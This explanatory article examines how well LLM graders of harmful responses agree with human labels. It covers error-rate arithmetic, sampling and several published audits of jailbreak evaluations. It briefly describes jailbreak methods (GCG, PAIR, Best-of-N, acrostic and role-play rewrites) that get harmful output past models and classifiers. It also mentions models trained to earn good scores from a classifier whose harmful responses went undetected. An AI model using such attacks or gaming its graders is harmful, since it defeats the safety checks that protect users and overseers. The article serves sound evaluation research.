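# Checking LLM graders of harmful content against human labels: sampling, error correction and cost

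## What a grader of harmful content reports, and how its errors are counted

Researchers test the safety of a language model by sending it many requests, some of them openly harmful, and counting how often it gives a harmful response. One test can produce thousands of responses, too many for people to read, so a second language model usually labels each one harmful or not. This second model is the grader, which many papers call a judge. Researchers then publish the share of responses that the grader labels harmful as the tested model's rate of harmful behaviour. Graders label some harmless responses harmful and miss some harmful ones, so the published share can differ a good deal from the share that careful human readers would find. To check a grader, people label some of the same responses and count an error wherever the grader's label differs from theirs.

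### The pipeline and its headline rate

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, set out a procedure that is still typical. An attack method takes the description of a harmful behaviour and writes prompts meant to elicit it. (Attacks that get round a model's training to refuse go by the name of jailbreaks.) The model under test completes each prompt. A classifier reads each completion beside the description of the behaviour and returns 1 if the completion is an instance of it, 0 if not. The attack success rate is the average of these values:

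attack success rate = (1/N) × Σ c(completion, behaviour)

Here N is the number of prompts and c is the classifier. The formula includes no human judgement, and a different classifier could give a different rate for the same responses.

AI companies report similar figures. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the main measure for disallowed content is "not_unsafe", the share of responses that contain nothing the relevant OpenAI policy forbids. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, would break those policies after release. It took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled those replies automatically. For harassment, the forecast was about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns. OpenAI describes these as turns that "would be graded as violating" the policy, and concedes that the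 labels may lack precision for rare behaviours. It also warns against comparing these scores with those in its older system cards, because its policies and graders have changed.

### Two kinds of grader, and the case for trusting them

Early jailbreak studies often graded responses without a language model. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), they searched the start of each response for stock refusal phrases and counted every response without one as a success. But a response can avoid "I'm sorry" and still contain nothing useful to an attacker.

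Language-model graders took over, and *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes two main forms. A fine-tuned safety classifier is a model trained further on labelled responses to return a verdict or a score and little else. A prompted grader is a general-purpose model that receives the request, the response and a written rubric, and replies with a label. The prompted grader is easier to adapt, because changing the definition of harm only requires changing the rubric. A classifier with public weights is easier to reproduce. Mazeika and colleagues objected to graders behind a company's interface because the company can change the model without warning, or withdraw it.

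Two works from 2024 did much to establish confidence in graders by measuring how often they agreed with people. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, an open model, on verdicts from GPT-4. The resulting classifier agreed with human labels on 93.2% of about 600 completions, compared with 88.4% for a GPT-4 grader from earlier work and 69.9% for a method that mainly detects refusals.

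Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a prompted grader around the usefulness of the response to an attacker. The grader decides whether the model refused, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the response is. With the two ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

so that a refusal scores 0 and so does an incoherent ramble. They also fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 2B, on about 15,000 responses that the prompted version had scored. Five hired labellers rated responses from four models under 17 jailbreaks, and the median rating for each of 1,361 responses served as the truth. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.484 on average, and four prompted graders from earlier work overstated it by 0.15 to 0.35. The StrongREJECT rubric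 was 0.012 too high and the HarmBench classifier 0.013.

These are good results, but an agreement figure depends on the set of responses used to measure it. Mazeika and colleagues used the classifier's own verdicts to pick completions in pairs, one positive and one negative, so their set contains far more flagged responses than many evaluations do. They also used that set to tune the GPT-4 prompts from which the classifier learned, so the 93.2% does not come from a fresh test set. Yang and colleagues point out that this comparison and a similar one for another benchmark each covered only six measures and fewer than 650 samples, and that the designers mainly wanted to show that their own measure worked. Later evidence is much less favourable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four graders, including *HarmBench*'s classifier, with 6,642 human labels of responses to attacks and found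 that accuracy often fell close to chance.

Whether a grader is fine-tuned or prompted also does not determine how well it agrees with people. Mu ran six graders on the same two human-labelled sets and gave every prompted grader the same underlying model. On a set of 400 responses, the fine-tuned HarmBench classifier reached 88.3% accuracy, the StrongREJECT rubric 89.5%, and JADES, a prompted grader that splits each request into weighted sub-questions, 92.3%. Two other prompted graders, from the benchmarks JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar, agreed with people noticeably less than the HarmBench classifier did.

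### The two-by-two table

A grader's accuracy alone is a poor guide to the error in a reported harmful rate. Estimating that error requires counting harmless responses labelled harmful separately from harmful responses labelled harmless. The corpus is the full set of responses whose harmful rate the evaluators want to report. A reference label is the human label for a response, after labellers settle any disagreement. The true harmful rate is the share of the corpus that would receive the reference label "harmful", and the flagged rate is the share that the grader labels harmful.

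Take an invented corpus of 10,000 responses, of which 8%, or 800, are truly harmful. Suppose the grader flags 80% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Crossing its verdicts with the reference labels gives four counts:

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 640 | 460 | 1,100 |
| Grader passes | 160 | 8,740 | 8,900 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

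The grader catches 640 harmful responses and misses 160. It also raises 460 false alarms, so it flags 11.0% of all responses. All the usual measures are ratios of these counts or simple combinations of them, and differ mainly in the denominator.

| Measure | Definition | In this corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | share of truly harmful responses that the grader flags | 640 / 800 = 80% |
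| False negative rate | share of truly harmful responses that it passes | 160 / 800 = 20% |
| Specificity | share of truly harmless responses that it passes | 8,740 / 9,200 = 95% |
| False positive rate | share of truly harmless responses that it flags | 460 / 9,200 = 5% |
| Precision | share of flagged responses that are truly harmful | 640 / 1,100 = 58% |
| Negative predictive value | share of passed responses that are truly harmless | 8,740 / 8,900 = 98% |
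| Accuracy, or agreement | share of all responses with the right verdict | 9,380 / 10,000 = 93.8% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 67% |
| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.75 |

Youden's J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance, is 0.64 here.

An accuracy of 93.8% is only 1.8 percentage points above the 92% that a grader would score by passing every response unread. Accuracy also depends on the make-up of the test set, even when the grader and its error rates stay the same. This grader's accuracy would be 87.5% on equal numbers of truly harmful and truly harmless responses. It would be 78.2% on equal numbers of flagged and passed responses, which is roughly how Mazeika and colleagues assembled their test set.

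One of Mu's results shows the problem in real data. The JailbreakBench grader was 85.5% accurate on 330 responses, 73 of them successful jailbreaks, while a grader that flagged nothing would have been 77.9% accurate. The JailbreakBench grader's precision was only 64.7% and its F1 69.6%. These figures imply that it caught 55 successes, missed 18 and raised 30 false alarms, so it flagged 85 responses (25.8%) where people had found 73 (22.1%).

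A grader that gives scores, as StrongREJECT does, needs a threshold before anyone can fill in the table. Raising the threshold can only remove flags, so sensitivity falls or stays the same, while specificity rises or stays the same. Each threshold in effect creates a separate grader with its own error rates to estimate.

### From the true rate to the flagged rate

Flagged responses come from two places. A share of the corpus equal to the true harmful rate is harmful, and the grader flags it at a rate equal to its sensitivity. The rest is harmless, and the grader flags it at a rate of 1 − specificity. Adding the two parts gives

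flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

In the invented corpus this is 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.064 + 0.046 = 0.110. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same equation for graders that mark answers correct or incorrect, and use it to work out when the raw rate is too high and when it is too low. The two kinds of error pull against each other: false alarms add 4.6 points here and misses take away 1.6, which leaves the flagged rate 3 points too high. They cancel exactly when

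true rate = (1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

This grader's false positives and false negatives cancel out when the true rate of harmful content is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. The grader overstates the rate when the true rate is lower than that and understates it when the true rate is higher.

| True harmful rate | Flagged rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
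| 2% | 6.5% | 25% |
| 4% | 8.0% | 40% |
| 8% | 11.0% | 58% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 80% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 94% |

Precision ranges from 0% to 94% across the table, even though the grader is the same in every row. Precision measured on a corpus full of successful attacks is therefore not a reliable estimate of precision on ordinary traffic, where harm is rare.

The table also shows that differences between models are smaller in the flagged rates than in the true rates. If a developer halves the true harmful rate from 8% to 4%, the flagged rate only drops from 11% to 8%. In general, the difference in flagged rates equals the difference in true rates multiplied by Youden's J, here 0.75, provided the grader's error rates are the same for both models. Solving the equation for the true rate gives the standard correction, which needs good estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

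When violations are very rare, specificity matters most. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 10,000 would produce about 10 false flags per 100,000 turns, more than the 8.6 in OpenAI's forecast for harassment. Sampling noise aside, OpenAI's grader must therefore have a specificity above 99.99% on that traffic. Even then, readers can't tell from the forecast alone whether most or hardly any of the 8.6 are real violations.

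### The usual interval leaves out the grader's errors

Evaluators who give an interval for a flagged rate commonly use the binomial formula:

flagged rate ± 1.96 × √(flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate) / number of responses)

With a flagged rate of 0.11 and 10,000 responses, the margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, so the report would give a range of 10.4% to 11.6%. The true rate of 8% is more than nine standard errors below the flagged rate.

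The interval is calculated correctly, but it measures only how much the flagged rate would vary if the same model answered a new batch of similar requests and the same grader read the answers. The calculation treats every verdict as correct, so it doesn't account for the 460 false alarms and 160 misses. Grading more responses would narrow the interval but leave it centred around 11%. The margin would be 0.2 percentage points with 100,000 responses and 0.06 with a million. With 400 responses, the interval would typically be about 7.9% to 14.1%, which contains the true rate only because it is so wide.

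Souly and colleagues calculate that, with the 313 prompts in their benchmark, the worst-case margin for a jailbreak's average score is 1.64 × √(0.25 / 313), or 0.046, at 90% confidence. This margin does not include the grader's error. The omission matters little for their rubric, whose scores exceeded the human labels by an average of 0.012. For a grader that searches for refusal phrases, the same margin would leave out an error ten times as large as the margin itself.

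### Checking the denominators in a published table

Authors do not always use these measures in the standard way, and a reader who copies an error rate without its denominator can badly misjudge a grader. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested three commercial models with harmful requests in English and Hausa, phrased in different tenses. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written rubric, labelled 64.8% of 1,440 responses unsafe. Two human experts annotated 270 of the responses, and the grader's labels matched theirs on 234 (86.7%). The paper reports a precision of 94.4%, a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6% for the grader.

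These figures cannot all be right under the standard definitions. The overall error rate is an average of the false negative and false positive rates, weighted by the numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so it must lie between them. Here it is 13.3%, which is higher than both and equal to their sum, as it would be if both rates had the whole sample as their denominator. The paper supports this reading, because it mentions 26 harmful responses that the grader missed, and 26 / 270 is 9.6%. The other 10 of the 36 mismatches must be false positives, and 10 / 270 is 3.7%.

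The precision then determines the rest of the table to within a response or two. If 10 false alarms make up 5.6% of the flagged responses, the grader flagged about 178, of which about 168 were harmful.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | about 168 | 10 | about 178 |
| Grader passes | 26 | about 66 | about 92 |
| Total | about 194 | about 76 | 270 |

The grader flagged 178 of the 270 responses, or 66%, close to the 64.8% it flagged in all 1,440. On the usual definitions, its false negative rate is 13.4%, because it missed 26 of 194 violations, and its false positive rate is 13.2%, because it wrongly flagged 10 of 76 harmless responses. With so few harmless responses, the false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 23%. Said and Sani comment that the grader misses one violation in ten and is rarely too strict, but these rates mean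 it misses more than one in eight and wrongly flags harmless responses about as often.

Their main conclusion about the grader still holds. They call their attack success rates lower bounds, and in the sample the grader flagged fewer responses than people judged harmful, 66% against 72%. By coincidence, the flagged-rate formula gives 66% for this sample with either the published or the recalculated error rates. But the published rates are misleading for a corpus with less harmful content. At a true harmful rate of 8%, they give an expected flagged rate of 10.6%, while the recalculated rates give 19.0%, with nearly two thirds of those flags false.

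Said and Sani also report that the grader's stated confidence averaged 0.99, and take this as a sign that it was applying the rubric well. But the grader agreed with people only 86.7% of the time on the sample, so it is poorly calibrated in the forecasting sense, which concerns whether stated probabilities match how often the verdicts are right. Lee and colleagues use "calibration dataset" to mean a set of responses with both human labels and grader verdicts, from which they estimate sensitivity and specificity in order to correct the reported rate. This kind of calibration doesn't require the grader to state any confidence, and it is what "calibration" means from here on.

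## Why a grader must be checked on the corpus it will score

An agreement figure from one dataset can be wrong for another even when the grader is the same. The new corpus may contain a different share of harmful responses, and that alone changes accuracy and precision. Its responses may also be easier or harder to grade because they come from a different model or attack, or involve a different kind of harm. Sensitivity and specificity then change as well.

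### One grader at three harmful rates

Precision rises with the true harmful rate, as the invented corpus showed. The formula is

precision = (true rate × sensitivity) / (true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity))

A flag multiplies the odds that a response is harmful by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). For the grader in the invented corpus, this is 0.80 / 0.05, or 16. If 1% of responses are harmful, the odds start at 1 to 99 and a flag raises them to 16 to 99, a probability of 13.9%.

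| True harmful rate | Precision | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.9% | 94.9% | 0.22 |
| 8% | 58.2% | 93.8% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 94.1% | 87.5% | 0.75 |

When 1% of the corpus is harmful, about six in seven of the grader's flags are false. Accuracy is still highest at that rate, while kappa is lowest.

Harmful rates this far apart occur within a single benchmark. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduced HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 human-labelled responses from 11 model configurations. The labellers judged 4.9% of the responses to plain harmful requests to be successful attacks, and 58.8% of the responses to a multi-turn attack called Actor. If its error rates stayed the same, the grader from the invented corpus would have a precision of 45% on the plain requests and 96% on Actor.

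*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compares a language-model grader with human hate-speech labels on an original and an extended set of responses. Recall was 0.92 on both sets, while precision fell from 0.817 to 0.785 and accuracy rose from 0.866 to 0.913. These figures imply that about 47% of the original set and 26% of the extended set was hateful, and that the grader's false positive rate fell from about 18% to 9%. The smaller share of hateful responses would have lowered precision to about 0.65 if the false positive rate had stayed at 18%, but the fall in that rate partly offset the effect.

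*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares four graders with the majority vote of three human annotators on the same 596 HarmBench completions. One grader is HarmBench's fine-tuned classifier, and the other three are small general-purpose models with a short rubric. The last column below is calculated from Gao's true-positive counts, which imply that about 270 of the completions were harmful.

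| Grader | Precision | Recall | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |

The measured attack success rate for one set of responses could therefore have been anywhere from 3% to 53%. Gao did not tune the rubric and ran every model in compressed 4-bit form, so the low recall of the general models is weak evidence about larger graders.

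Gao recommends multiplying a reported attack success rate by the grader's precision. This corrects for false alarms but not for misses, and it works only if the precision was measured on the same corpus. The counts imply that the HarmBench classifier flags about 16% of harmless completions. With the same error rates on the invented corpus, where 8% of responses are harmful, it would flag 22.5% of all responses, with a precision of 0.35. Multiplying 22.5% by 0.35 gives 7.8%, close to the true 8%, whereas using the HarmBench precision of 0.835 gives 18.8%.

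### Error rates that change with the responses

Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, has scored very differently on different sets. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.90 against the consensus of two human raters on 97 responses, while Lin and colleagues measured a kappa of −0.006 on HAJailBench. Google's ShieldGemma-9B scored 0.74 on the first set and 0.35 on the second.

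A different harmful rate can't explain a kappa of zero, because kappa is zero only when Youden's J is zero. Llama Guard 3's verdicts on HAJailBench therefore carried almost no information about the human labels. Part of the gap may come from the 97 responses, which exclude every item on which the two raters disagreed and so leave out the most doubtful cases. The classifier's setup may also have contributed to a result as low as −0.006. Even in the favourable study, Llama Guard 3 overestimated attack success in one control condition, putting it at 32.3% when the human raters found it far lower.

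In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced such changes to particular ways of prompting. They wrote 538 risky queries in Chinese, rewrote them with 21 kinds of transformation, and collected answers from four large models. Seven safety classifiers then labelled the answers. On the 35,508 answers to transformed queries, recall ranged from 23% for WildGuard to 64% for YuFeng-XGuard.

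Some transformations caused much larger failures than the averages suggest. Some asked for an acrostic, which spreads the harmful message over the beginnings of successive lines. When the model had to compose one, about 70% of the answers were unsafe, and no classifier caught more than 14% of those. On three role-play templates, a classifier called PolyGuard made the opposite error and flagged more than 98% of the safe answers. The reference labels are only partly human, since strong language models proposed them and three experts checked between 20% and 80% of the cases, more where the models disagreed.

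Yang, Huang and colleagues also found that disagreement with the reference labels rose after transformation in 45 of 49 combinations of classifier and harm category. Disagreement was highest for sexual content and a mixed "other" category. The rise alone is weak evidence that the classifiers got worse, because unsafe answers also became more common, rising from about 2% to 20% on average. On the transformed queries, Qwen3Guard's error rates were 55% for unsafe answers and 7% for safe ones, counting its "disputed" verdicts as safe. If those rates were held fixed, the increase in unsafe answers alone would raise its disagreement from 7.7% to 16.4%. The separate recall and false positive figures for each transformation are much stronger evidence.

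### The coin-flip audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, by Leo Schwinn and colleagues, set out to measure how graders cope with different attacks, responding models and kinds of harm. The team took 100 of the 400 requests in HarmBench's test set and put them to four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen3 32B. They used five methods:

- Direct prompting sends the plain request and samples repeatedly.
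- GCG appends a string of text that an optimiser has tuned to make the model start by agreeing.
- GCG-REINFORCE tunes the string with the help of a grader's verdicts.
- PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the prompt over several rounds.
- Best-of-N makes random character changes to the request, draws up to 10,000 responses and keeps the one a grader considers most likely to be harmful.

A fine-tuned StrongREJECT grader scored the responses from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. The team labelled 2,370 responses and hired labellers labelled another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. They rated each response on a five-point scale and counted a rating of 3 (partial compliance) or higher as harmful, even if the instructions would fail in practice. The team reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

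For the main accuracy test, Schwinn and colleagues drew 2,746 of these responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of model and attack, so guessing would score 50%. They audited Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3, and many of the scores were close to 50%. On direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier scored 45% for Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% for Gemma 27B's. Responses from the larger models were generally slightly easier to grade, but no attack was consistently the hardest across models. Accuracy also varied by request. Keeping only the 41 requests that the graders handled best raised average accuracy to 70%. The paper gives the average before this selection as 57% in the text and 53% in a caption.

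A different threshold would not have fixed the graders' errors. AUROC, the usual threshold-independent measure, is the chance that a grader scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so 0.5 means guessing. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B's responses, AUROC ranged from 0.48 under the GCG-REINFORCE attack to 0.64 under GCG.

### How far the coin-flip result reaches

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that graders do only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial evaluations. Their figures support this for the responses they tested, but those responses don't represent a whole corpus. StrongREJECT had already wrongly marked every harmless response in the test as harmful. The test leaves out the plain refusals that fill most attack corpora, which graders usually get right, and the harmful responses that StrongREJECT marked harmless.

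The invented corpus shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose a second grader has the same overall sensitivity (80%) and specificity (95%) as the first, but repeats four fifths of the first grader's false alarms.

| Second grader flags | Among the first grader's flags | Among the first grader's passes | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 560 of 640 | 80 of 160 | 640 of 800 |
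| Harmless responses | 368 of 460 | 92 of 8,740 | 460 of 9,200 |

On a balanced sample of the first grader's flags, the second grader would grade 87.5% of the harmful responses and 20% of the harmless ones correctly, an accuracy of 54%. Its accuracy on the whole corpus is 93.8%. A grader can therefore score near chance on selected responses and still be usable. This doesn't show that the four audited graders are usable, because nobody labelled the rest of their corpus.

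The paper also reports the labellers' results inconsistently. It gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, although 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts must be right and the percentages swapped, because Schwinn and colleagues say that the number of responses falls steadily as the score goes from 1 to 5. If so, the three harmful levels can hold at most 60% of the responses.

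StrongREJECT's precision on these responses was therefore about 22%, although it closely matched human ratings in Souly and colleagues' test. Much of the gap could come from a difference in the share of responses that were harmful. The grader in the invented corpus would also have a precision of 22% if 1.7% of responses were harmful, and Schwinn and colleagues note that the vast majority of attack attempts fail.

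HAJailBench gives a fairer test of the general claim, because people labelled its responses whether or not a grader had flagged them. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.76 there, well above chance, while the best of the three fine-tuned classifiers, ShieldGemma-9B, reached only 0.35. The comparison may slightly favour GPT-4o, because its scores influenced which labels people reconsidered. Lin and colleagues sent a response for a second human review when the scores from the first labeller, GPT-4o and DeepSeek spanned more than two points on a ten-point scale. The reviewers did not see GPT-4o's scores. The "coin flip" description fits some classifiers on jailbreak responses, but not graders in general.

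### False alarms under repeated sampling

The audit's finding about attack success rates depends less on its balanced test set. Evaluators often count an attack on a request as successful if the grader flags any of the responses it produced. Each additional response is then another chance of a false alarm. If a model never answers harmfully and the grader's errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag in K responses is

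1 − (1 − false positive rate)^K

If a grader has a false positive rate of 5% and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% for 10 harmless responses and 99% for 100. Best-of-N may draw 10,000 responses per request, and at that number even a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce a false success on 63% of requests. In practice, errors on similar responses tend to occur together, so the chance grows more slowly, but it still rises with the number of responses.

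Schwinn and colleagues corrected each attack's measured success rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision on that attack's responses. In one of their comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request before declaring success. If each flag had an independent 22% chance of being right, ten flags would include at least one real success 91% of the time. But if the model never answers a request harmfully, all ten flags would be false, and collecting more would only add false confidence.

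Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar experiment without any attack. They put 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. In the main benchmark, neither a search for refusal phrases nor Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT criteria had counted any successes on these requests. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% according to the phrase search and 50% according to Qwen3-30B. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic. Some of the 50% may be real, since a model that refuses once can comply on a later try, but the share is unknown without human labels. Nguyen and colleagues advise validating the whole procedure, including how it picks among responses, because a grader's error rate on single responses understates its error rate on requests.

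### Agreement between graders

A second grader is a poor substitute for human labels because graders can make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues measured how strongly their four graders agreed on each request. On several requests, the graders were almost unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels. For at least three of the four graders, accuracy fell to between 17% and 30% on responses that the other three all got wrong. If the graders' errors were independent, accuracy would have stayed near its usual 50% to 60%. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the human labels, which would also show up as graders agreeing against a person.

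Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, found the same overlap on a different dataset. They studied Jev, a commercial classifier that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Of 267 responses that humans had labelled harmful, Jev confidently classified 30 as harmless. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of those 30, and WildGuard missed 16. If Llama Guard 3's errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have missed about three. Anyone who collects human labels only where graders disagree will not find these shared errors.

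### Style in place of content

Graders may share errors partly because they react to features that usually accompany safe responses. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models which of two responses was safer. In one test, the responses were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the response with the apology almost every time. Command R tended to choose the one without it, and Command R Plus showed almost no preference.

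In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared responses from two models and added the apology to all of one model's responses. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points, a far smaller effect but large enough to reverse a close comparison. Citing a fake source made several graders rate a response as less safe. The graders date from 2024 or earlier and were choosing between two responses, so the effect sizes may not apply to current graders or to labelling single responses. Gao's tests on single responses also found that adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text can flip a grader's verdict.

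Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the graders closest to human judgement were not reliably the most resistant to these features. They explain that if 80% of the safe responses in a labelled set contain an apology, a grader can score well by looking for apologies. Its agreement figure could match that of a grader that recognises harm, but it would fail on a corpus in which the model apologises and then complies.

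### Newer graders

Several checks from 2026 are more encouraging. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), an author labelled 624 responses to two kinds of jailbreak without seeing the labels from the grader, DeepSeek-V3.2. The two agreed on 98.6% of responses, and the grader had a false positive rate of 2.3% and a false negative rate of 0.8%. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator on 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mix of the two. On the more detailed rubric questions of *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark for national security and public safety, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a kappa of 0.72.

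These studies drew the labelled responses from their own evaluations, so anyone using the same graders on other responses still needs to check them. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, agreed with people on 93% of 200 responses in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026). When Lee, Moon and colleagues tried it on responses where Jev's verdict was uncertain, it flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on the same kind of response, flagging 25.8% of the harmless ones and catching eight of the nine harmful ones. But when they gave it ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, it caught only one, as did Claude Opus 5.5. Ten cases are few, and they came from models trained to earn good scores from Jev, but they show that a stronger grader can do well on one part of a corpus and miss nearly all the harmful responses in another.

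Checking a grader on responses that merely resemble the corpus can also give misleading error rates. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compared its automated evaluator with human labels on 859 responses. The evaluator missed 16.4% of the hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates it would flag at least 37.9% of any corpus, even one with no hazardous responses, but in the benchmark itself it flagged only 11.08% of responses to plain prompts and 18.65% of responses to attacks. If the 37.9% is a share of safe responses, as it appears to be, the evaluator's error rates in the benchmark must have been quite different from those in the check.

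The labelled responses came from 15 prompts, 10 attacks and 12 systems, while the benchmark used 264 prompts and eight systems and included two attacks absent from the labelled set. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator's error may vary by attack, hazard and system.

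## Fixing the definition of harm and collecting human labels

A grader's measured error rates depend on the human labels as much as on the grader. If the labellers follow one definition of harm and the grader's prompt states another, every response on which the two definitions differ counts as a grader error. A workable order for the whole job is:

1. Write one rubric for the labellers and the grader, with a rule for responses that comply only in part.
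2. Have people label a small tuning set, and use it to improve the rubric and the grader's prompt.
3. Freeze the grader: its model version, prompt, sampling settings, threshold and the rule for unreadable verdicts.
4. Draw a validation sample, meaning responses from the corpus that will receive both a grader verdict and a reference label, and have people label it without seeing the verdicts.
5. Settle disagreements between labellers, and only then compare the reference labels with the grader's verdicts.

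### Willingness or usable content

Under some rubrics, a response is harmful if the model goes along with a harmful request. Under others, the response must contain something that would help the person carry it out. A response that opens with "Sure, here's how" and continues with made-up chemistry is harmful under the first definition but not the second. The first definition is better for testing whether refusal training held, while the second is closer to measuring what an attacker gains.

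Some evaluations need a different definition of harm, because a response can encourage harmful behaviour without containing any dangerous information. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted approval for a bad decision such as taking up smoking. In two of the three settings, the grader scored how strongly a response encouraged the harmful behaviour from 1 to 10, and the team checked its scores against those of three human annotators.

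The choice of definition changes both the true harmful rate and the grader's measured accuracy. Suppose 300 of the 9,200 harmless responses in the invented corpus comply willingly but contain nothing usable, and the grader flags all 300. Under the usable-content test, those flags are false alarms, the true rate is 8%, and the grader has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Under the willingness test, the flags are correct, and the same verdicts give a true rate of 11%, 85% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

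Partial compliance needs its own rule, because many responses to attacks fall between a refusal and a full answer. A model may give half the steps, or stay so general that the reader learns nothing new. Schwinn and colleagues, in the coin-flip audit, counted partial compliance as harmful. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied requests for help getting round unjust or absurd rules, and counted a response as helping only if it gave concrete advice the user could follow. They classed a long, sympathetic answer that left the user no better able to get round the rule as "deflects", a separate category. Either approach can work if the rubric states it and gives borderline examples. Labellers can also record graded ratings, with the cut-off fixed beforehand, so that readers who prefer another cut-off can recalculate the rate.

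### Twelve wordings of one rubric

A team that has agreed on a rubric must still decide how to word the grader's prompt. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts that all defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in the request. Half the prompts told the grader to split the response into claims and assess each one, and half asked for a single overall judgement. Within each half, some prompts gave the grader an expert persona and others did not. Each of the four combinations had three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used each prompt to grade six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests.

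For DeepSeek V3, the measured harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of that range came from phrasing, since the three wordings of a single combination differed by up to 20.1 points. The rate was 20.3% when the prompt opened with "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% when it opened with "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". For GPT-4.1, which complied much less often, the range was only 2.1 points.

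The swing was 39.6 points on copyright requests, 5.4 on misinformation and zero on harassment. Copyright makes up 100 of the 400 requests, so it accounts for roughly four fifths of the 12-point swing in the average across the six models. This share is approximate because the paper's category averages imply a lower overall rate than its averages by model. Zhang suggests that people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The shared rubric's test of "actionable information" is also hard to apply to song lyrics. A separate rule for copyright would probably have reduced the swing.

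In a second experiment with three graders, GLM-5 had an average harmful rate of 14.2%, against 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The difference came from the wording of the prompts and doesn't show that GLM-5 is stricter. GLM-5 received only the third wording of each combination, and those wordings also gave high rates in the main experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6's published rates for those four prompts average about 17%, which is higher than GLM-5's figure.

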